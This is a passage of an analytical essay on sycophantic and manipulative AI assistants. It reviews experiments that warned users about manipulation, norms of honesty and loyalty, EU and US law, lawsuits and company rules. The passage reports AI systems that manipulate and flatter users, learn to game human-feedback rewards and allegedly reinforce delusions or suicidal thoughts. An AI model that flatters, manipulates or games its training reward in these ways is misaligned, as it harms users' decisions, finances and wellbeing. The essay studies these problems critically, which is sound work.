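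The 1999 principles allowed an exception where disclosure would "significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal". That exception is too generous, because almost every manipulator thinks their goal is ethical. A company could also meet the disclosure norm by burying the information in its terms of service. A better test is whether the influence would still work if the user understood it while it was happening. Passing this test isn't sufficient, since an open guilt trip may work on someone who recognises it. But an influence that fails the test depends on the user's ignorance, which is a good reason to avoid it.

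In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI model that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, such as one that favoured risky financial decisions. After the model's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the manipulative replies, and users could click on one to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic behind it and the hidden aim it might serve.

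People without these disclosures moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the model's position, while people with them moved only 3.3. But everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative model, so the results don't show whether people rejected the manipulation in particular or would have distrusted any advice that came with a warning.

The warnings were also unusually well informed, because they came from the plan the model had made before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues had tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model barely agreed with them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for making persuaders disclose their methods than for giving users a tool to detect them.

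In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a manipulation detector, shown as a cartoon dog that barks beside the chat. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with an AI scripted to use flattery, brand bias and other manipulative behaviour in ten of its 28 replies. One group had no help, and two groups learned about such tactics beforehand. The other two received warnings during the conversation. One of these groups could dismiss the warnings, while the other had to answer them in writing.

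Without help, people followed the AI's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. With warnings they could dismiss, they did so 53.7% of the time, and the share who picked a more expensive, lower-rated hotel fell from 50% to 13%. No other version had a statistically significant effect. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that a written answer is worse than a dismissable warning, only that it brought no clear benefit. The detector agreed with the script on about 80% of replies, but one that never flagged anything would have agreed on 64%.

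### Noticing influence and resisting it

Participants in the AI Watchdog trial could flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80% never did. The warnings that changed people's choices did not lead them to flag more replies or to report afterwards that they had seen more manipulation. People may have seen no need to flag a reply they had already been warned about. But the trials together suggest that noticing influence is different from resisting it.

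| Intervention | Effect on noticing | Effect on resisting |
|---|---|---|
| AI label (Gallegos and colleagues) | Most people believed it | None detected |
| "Sponsored" label and warning (Salvi and colleagues) | Detection score rose from 17.9% to 35.1% | No significant change in choices |
| Each tactic and hidden aim (Smith and colleagues) | Advice seemed more biased | Movement towards the AI's view fell from 15.3 points to 3.3 |
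| Dismissable warnings (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | No detectable change | Slanted advice followed 53.7% of the time instead of 71.7% |

The two interventions that worked gave people a specific reason to doubt a particular reply before they had decided, while the labels gave only a general fact about the source. This difference could explain the results in the table, but the trials also differed in what was at stake, and nobody randomly assigned people to one kind of disclosure or the other.

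People who resisted the AI did not usually confront it. In Smith and colleagues' trial, people given disclosures accused the model of manipulation or told it to stop in under 5% of their messages. They disputed its claims about six times as often, and didn't resist at all in 41% of messages. The disclosures also lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice. Flattery was especially hard to resist. In the AI Watchdog trial, people flagged it only 4% of the time and followed the recommendation that came with it 77% of the time.

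### Be loyal to the user

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or a lawyer, who must put another person's interests first. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask how far a similar duty should apply to the companies that make AI assistants. They derive the values of benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care from human relationships. They consider special duties because users come to depend on an assistant, while the company can change or withdraw it with little loss to itself. For example, a man with poor eyesight might turn down a place on a support programme because his assistant already helps him get around the city, then lose that help when the company drops the feature.

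Manzini and colleagues think the moral reasons behind the duties of doctors and therapists also apply to developers when people rely on an assistant for essential needs, though they do not claim that the duties themselves apply directly. At a minimum, developers should limit the harm from ending a service and should not design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance by having them tell users they missed them. Therapists offer a model because they combine friendliness with some emotional distance.

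Loyalty covers cases that the other norms miss. The gym's assistant could be truthful, mention walking and disclose that the gym pays for the assistant, yet still use every fair means to sell the man a membership. A loyal assistant would tell him to try walking first if that suited him better.

The strongest objection is that a company with a billion users can't be loyal to each of them as a lawyer is to a client. Two of its users may be bidding for the same house, and a law firm would have to turn one of them away. Companies also have duties to shareholders, and a business that licenses an assistant expects it to serve the business. Manzini and colleagues add that loyalty to a user is limited when it would harm other people.

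It is also unclear what loyalty requires when the user's wishes and interests differ. An assistant that agrees with everything the user says can look very loyal. A more modest duty avoids much of this difficulty. The company should not profit from advice it has reason to think is bad for the user, and it should remove any conflict of interest or leave the advice to someone else. No experiment described here tested whether even this duty would improve the advice users get.

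### Do not train on raw approval or engagement

The norms discussed so far apply to what an assistant says or how its owner behaves towards users. If training rewards the opposite behaviour, these norms have to counteract that training in every conversation. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that training systems to win clicks could produce falsehoods without the developers knowing. Later experiments supported this warning. El and Zou's models, for example, became less accurate while learning to please an audience.

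Manzini and colleagues point out that clicks and ratings are a poor guide to people's ideal preferences, the ones they would have if they were fully informed and had time to think. The man may click on the reply that says he looks after himself well, and a year later wish he had heard something else.

The norm allows developers to use approval, as long as they don't use it raw. A good argument against ignoring approval altogether is that nobody can measure ideal preferences, so a developer that ignored it would have to decide for itself what is good for people, and might be more wrong than they are. Developers can instead ask users again after they have seen the results of the advice, give raters the means to check an answer, and reward correctness where they can establish it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers, their model misled people far less often, but there is no such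 easy substitute for approval when the advice is about a marriage or a novel.

### Persuading people for their own good

People often want someone to persuade them. El-Sayed and colleagues give the examples of paying for coaching or help with losing weight. Ethicists have usually held that rational persuasion is always permissible, because it respects people's ability to reason. So an assistant may give the man good reasons to exercise, even ones he hadn't thought of. It may do so even if the insurer that provides it saves money when he is healthy, as long as it tells him that.

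Good reasons can still lead to harm when the persuader doesn't know enough. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The assistant should ask the man about his heart before it recommends sprints, and send him to his doctor if the answer is worrying.

Suppose he tells the assistant, "Push me. I'll make excuses." The assistant may now nag him when he makes excuses, which it should not have done before. He chose the method, so the influence passes the disclosure test, and he can withdraw his consent at any time. But his consent doesn't cover every method that works. El-Sayed and colleagues mention fitness coaches who combine sound medical reasons with body shaming, and he did not agree to be shamed when he asked for encouragement.

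A good aim does not justify a lie either. "Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology" (1999) describes bathroom scales that tell a teenage girl she weighs less than she does, to protect her from an eating disorder. The paper rejects the idea despite its kind motive, because if she found out, she might distrust every such device. Lying also seems to add little when the facts support the persuader's case. When Costello and colleagues told a model to argue against conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it did about as well as when it could lie.

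Those participants had agreed to discuss the theory, and that agreement matters when correcting false beliefs. If the man asks which crystals lower blood pressure, the assistant can't answer properly without telling him that none do. It would be quite different for the assistant to bring up his politics in a conversation about treadmills because its maker thinks he is mistaken. Manzini and colleagues say a good assistant helps users when they ask and in the way they expect. This is a good default, though slightly too strict, since a friend would mention a dangerous symptom unasked.

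### Ranking the norms

The table ranks the norms by the strength of the case for each, taking argument and evidence together.

| Norm | Argument | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| State only what is true | Strong for clear falsehoods, weaker for disputed claims | Strong: large experiments, with little cost to honest persuasion |
| Do not train on raw approval | Strong, because it deals with the cause | Fairly good: different rewards produced different behaviour, but mostly in small models |
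| Use no influence that depends on hiding it | Strong | Promising: one trial with ideal warnings and one small trial |
| Give the reasons that could change the decision | Fairly strong | Indirect |
| Say what you are and whose interests you serve | Strong as a right to know | Weak as protection |
| Be loyal to the user | Appealing, but its content is unclear | None yet |

The norms can conflict. Loyalty conflicts with truth if the man wants help writing to his insurer that he exercises three times a week when he doesn't. Truth should take priority, because a truth norm that yielded whenever a user wanted something would not protect anyone else, and he would have less reason to believe what the assistant tells him. Balance conflicts with truth when one side has no good reasons, and the assistant should then say so.

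Disclosure can damage trust that is well placed. In Smith and colleagues' trial, people trusted AI assistants in general less after dealing with a manipulative one. Those who had seen the disclosures lost more of their belief that assistants have users' interests at heart. That may be a reasonable response to a dishonest model. But the AI Watchdog detector produced more false alarms than missed cases, and a false alarm about sound medical advice could persuade a user to ignore that advice.

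The hardest conflict is between respecting users' choices and refusing to train on those choices. Developers can reduce it by letting users say in advance how they want the assistant to treat them, including how blunt it should be. But a user might ask for frankness and then switch it off after the first reply he dislikes. Respecting his autonomy means letting him do so, but if the developer then treats his decision as evidence that users don't want frankness, it is training on raw approval again.

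## Which rules bind developers now?

Few laws mention flattery by AI systems. Developers' duties come mostly from general rules on manipulation, disclosure and consumer protection, and from documents that developers wrote themselves.

Suppose a company finds that people use its assistant for longer when it praises their plans, and keeps the training reward that produces the praise. A retired bus driver in Lyon asks the assistant whether to lend €40,000, most of his savings, to his nephew's boat-hire business. The assistant calls the plan generous and shrewd, and never suggests looking at the nephew's accounts. He lends the money and loses it. Most other users lose far less; for example, one might waste an evening polishing a weak job application.

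### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices the Act prohibits, including certain forms of manipulation. The first draft of the manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament proposed adding manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording on manipulation unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

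The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
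- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The company in the example clearly meets the first condition. Under the Commission's reading of the second, a system can use manipulative techniques "purposefully" even if no human meant it to. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but this company has a weak claim to that exception because it knew about the praise and kept the reward.

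The third condition is harder to meet. The Commission requires a substantial loss of the ability to decide, and usually judges this by the system's effect on an average member of the affected group. The driver could have asked his bank or a friend. The company could also cite Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence that a somewhat sycophantic chatbot can still make people more accurate.

The fourth condition excludes most everyday flattery. Losing most of one's savings is probably significant financial harm, but spending an evening on a job application is not. The Commission's examples show roughly which harms it considers significant.

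| The Commission's example | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A well-being chatbot encourages dangerous exercise, and its maker took no suitable precautions | Yes, even if the maker never intended it |
| A companion app makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | It can, because this is significant psychological harm |
| A companion app's human manner makes users more engaged, without a likely risk of serious harm or unhealthy dependency | No |
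| A chatbot occasionally makes up facts, and its maker has warned users and added safeguards | Probably not, outside sensitive areas such as health |

Ordinary sycophancy resembles the last two examples more than the first two. The driver's case is arguable, but a regulator would have to show that the praise plausibly caused the loan and that the company could have foreseen this kind of loss. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the ban differently.

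A second ban protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It requires significant harm but not proof that a system impaired an informed decision, so it is easier to apply to an assistant that keeps children talking through flattery. The Commission excludes loneliness from this ban because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting a lonely person may break the first ban.

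EU consumer law prohibits misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase, even if they cause no significant harm. Even accurate information can violate the law if it is presented misleadingly. The law could cover a company that sells a subscription by promising honest advice while training its system to win users' approval. It fits the driver's loan less well, because he did not spend the €40,000 on anything the company sold.

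### Disclosure

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

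In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that the notice should help people avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust. One prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions will not. The Commission expects periodic reminders where the risks are greater, as with AI companions, financial advice and systems that talk to children. It also warns that people stop noticing repeated banners.

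The company could comply fully by telling the driver that he is talking to an AI system, without revealing that the assistant had learned to praise plans like his. Under the guidelines, AI agents that act on someone's behalf, such as by negotiating a purchase, must also disclose whom they represent. Complying with Article 50 does not protect a company from the ban on manipulation.

### The code of practice

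Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have further duties under the AI Act, and can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show how they meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

Signatories to the code must always assess four risks, one of which is "harmful manipulation". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the others as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. An election campaign run by AI agents fits this definition well, but an assistant that praises a loan to a nephew does not, because nobody has a strategy for changing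 what people believe about such loans.

Other parts of the code are more useful here. Signatories must also look for further risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health. They must consider a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive and how many people use it. If they learn or reasonably suspect that a model has contributed to a death, they must report it within 10 days to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The deadline is 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health.

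The developer must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on sale, or within 15 working days if the Office agrees to a delay. It must revise the report when further training undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the update. An update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 could therefore require a new assessment, but only if the company regarded sycophancy as part of a systemic risk.

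The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories must publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The European Union's amending regulation of 2026 gives the AI Office the power to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines when it supervises AI systems. The regulation also describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", so signing one does not prove that a company obeys the law.

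### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test requires the company to have intended harm.

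In May 2023 Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the FTC, applied these rules to chatbots in a post called *The Luring Test*. He warned companies against using people's trust in AI to steer them into harmful decisions about matters such as money, health and work. He also wanted chatbots to distinguish paid recommendations from other answers. A staff post creates no new duties, but the law it discusses still applies.

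An American in the driver's position would have a fairly good complaint. If the company had advertised candid advice, rewarding the assistant for users' praise would contradict a claim that mattered to customers. Even without such a claim, the FTC could argue that he couldn't reasonably avoid an influence he didn't know about. The company would reply that he could have asked someone else, and that many users benefit from an encouraging assistant.

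The unfairness test is also better suited to small losses than the EU ban is. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to many people can count as substantial injury. It added that emotional effects alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which would exclude much of the harm attributed to companion apps.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement.

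### State laws and attorneys general

New York and California were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and has similar requirements. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

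Neither law prohibits flattery. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement. A general assistant might fall outside these laws, depending on whether it can sustain a relationship with users or only answers their questions.

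California came closer to a rule against sycophancy in another bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of facts or safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he feared its broad restrictions could amount to a complete ban for minors.

State attorneys general can use existing consumer protection laws. In December 2025 more than 40 of them wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to undergo outside audits, separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, and notify users who had received harmful answers. The letter was a warning, and a company that ignored it would break the law only if its conduct violated a statute.

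### The lawsuits

The main lawsuits concern deaths and mental illness. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims continue, including a claim that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

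The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI designed it to create emotional dependence. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its answer to the suit, it argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Several allege that the same model's agreeableness reinforced delusions or contributed to suicides.

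These cases test whether the law treats an agreeable manner as a design fault. The bereaved families have to prove that the design contributed to a death, which is difficult when the person who died was already ill or in distress. The bus driver could show his loss more easily, but he would find it harder to sue because American courts are often reluctant to award damages in product liability cases when someone has lost only money.

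### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the narrower purpose of identifying dangerous capabilities. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported adding an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to the framework. The table compares the three documents, using OpenAI's text from 2025 and Anthropic's from January 2026.

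| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The model should not be sycophantic, and should give constructive feedback instead of automatic praise | Claude should not flatter or be sycophantic | Not covered |
| Manipulation | No steering through psychological manipulation, hidden facts or selective emphasis | No influence that bypasses a person's reason; reluctance to disclose an influence is a warning sign | Tracks models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, with severe harm |
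| Reliance and engagement | The model should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection; Claude should be engaging only as a trusted friend is | Not covered |

The assistant that praised the driver's loan would break OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. It would fall far short of Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns misuse and severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework for severe risks and left the subject to its Model Spec and usage policies.

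Anthropic's wording is the strictest on engagement, because it covers people who enjoy the assistant but would not approve of how much they use it. It is also the hardest to check, since nobody can easily observe what users would endorse on reflection. Both companies' texts mainly describe the model's behaviour and do not list the rewards used in training.

The companies mostly check compliance themselves. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, on tests designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. Anthropic's figures come from real use and a different measure, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's to determine whose models flatter more. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, but its published study did not cover flattery.

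In an unusual exercise in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from either company except OpenAI's o3. The exercise was voluntary, and no regulator requires the companies to repeat it. Public promises do have some legal force in the United States, where the FTC can treat a company as deceptive if its conduct contradicts what it tells customers.

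### What the rules miss

The EU ban can miss harm that is small for each person but large in total. Recital 29 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes harms that accumulate over time, and the Commission counts the number of people affected when it judges how serious a harm is. But the Commission adds that "individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". In a hypothetical example, if flattery cost each of ten million users €5 a year, the total would be €50 million, but no single user would have suffered significant harm.

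Intent matters less in law than critics often assume, at least on the Commission's reading of the ban. It matters more in the code of practice, where manipulation has to be "strategic", and in Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns misuse. Both descriptions fit deliberate propaganda better than flattery that a company's training produced by accident.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act offers a possible model for a better rule. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and also systems whose design or training makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" when the provider has not added adequate safeguards. Regulators could apply the same test to flattery without examining anyone's intentions, although agreeing on what counts as flattery would be much harder than agreeing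 on what counts as a sexual image.

Under Annex XI of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their training methods and "what the model is designed to optimise for", and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. But they could perhaps satisfy the requirement by writing "helpfulness", without mentioning that they measure it partly by clicks on a thumbs-up button. Annex XII, which lists what they must tell businesses that build products on the model, does not include what the model is optimised for. A bank that licenses the model and the customers who use it therefore have no right under that annex to learn that the model was trained to win users' praise.

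Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former US consumer protection officials, lists questions for companies about things outsiders do not know. These include how companies separate accuracy from user satisfaction during training, whether they have compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions to see which keeps more customers, and whether executives' pay depends on user growth.

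### The case against more law

The main legal objection in the United States is free speech. The First Amendment protects much false and flattering speech, and a law against agreeing too much would require the state to decide how much agreement is right. Users also have an interest in hearing what they choose to hear. In Garcia's case, the judge declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech at that early stage, but her ruling does not bind other courts.

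In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as protected expression when the platform was applying its own standards. It left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave and give them what they seem to want. A company that trains its assistant on clicks looks more like this undecided case, and might have less protection than one that trains on a published set of principles, which looks more like a platform applying its own standards.

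Undue influence is also difficult to define. Courts that set aside a gift or contract on this ground usually look for a relationship of trust and a deal that benefits the person who abused that trust. The driver trusted the assistant, but his nephew got the money. Ye and colleagues found that researchers disagree about which behaviours are sycophantic. Leiser (2024) calls for more precise definitions and broader protection in the EU's ban, but these aims are in tension. A precise list of banned tactics would leave out new ones, while a broad ban might make developers so cautious that their assistants stop offering comfort.

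Opponents can add that existing law already covers the worst cases, and that companies have reduced some kinds of sycophancy without a statute. These are good reasons not to ban flattery outright, but weaker objections to requiring developers to disclose which kinds of user feedback they train on. Such a rule would not restrict what an assistant may say or require anyone to define undue influence, and companies could keep the exact weights secret. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed such information when it explained the GPT-4o update.

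Disclosure would not be enough, however, because a developer could stop using clicks and still get flattery from another source, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when a model's own grading instructions rewarded agreement. A useful rule would also require developers to publish results from tests of the finished assistant, including tests of advice that has no single correct answer. Those tests would have the same problem of definition, but a poor test would mislead people about a product rather than punish a company for lawful speech, as a poor legal definition could.
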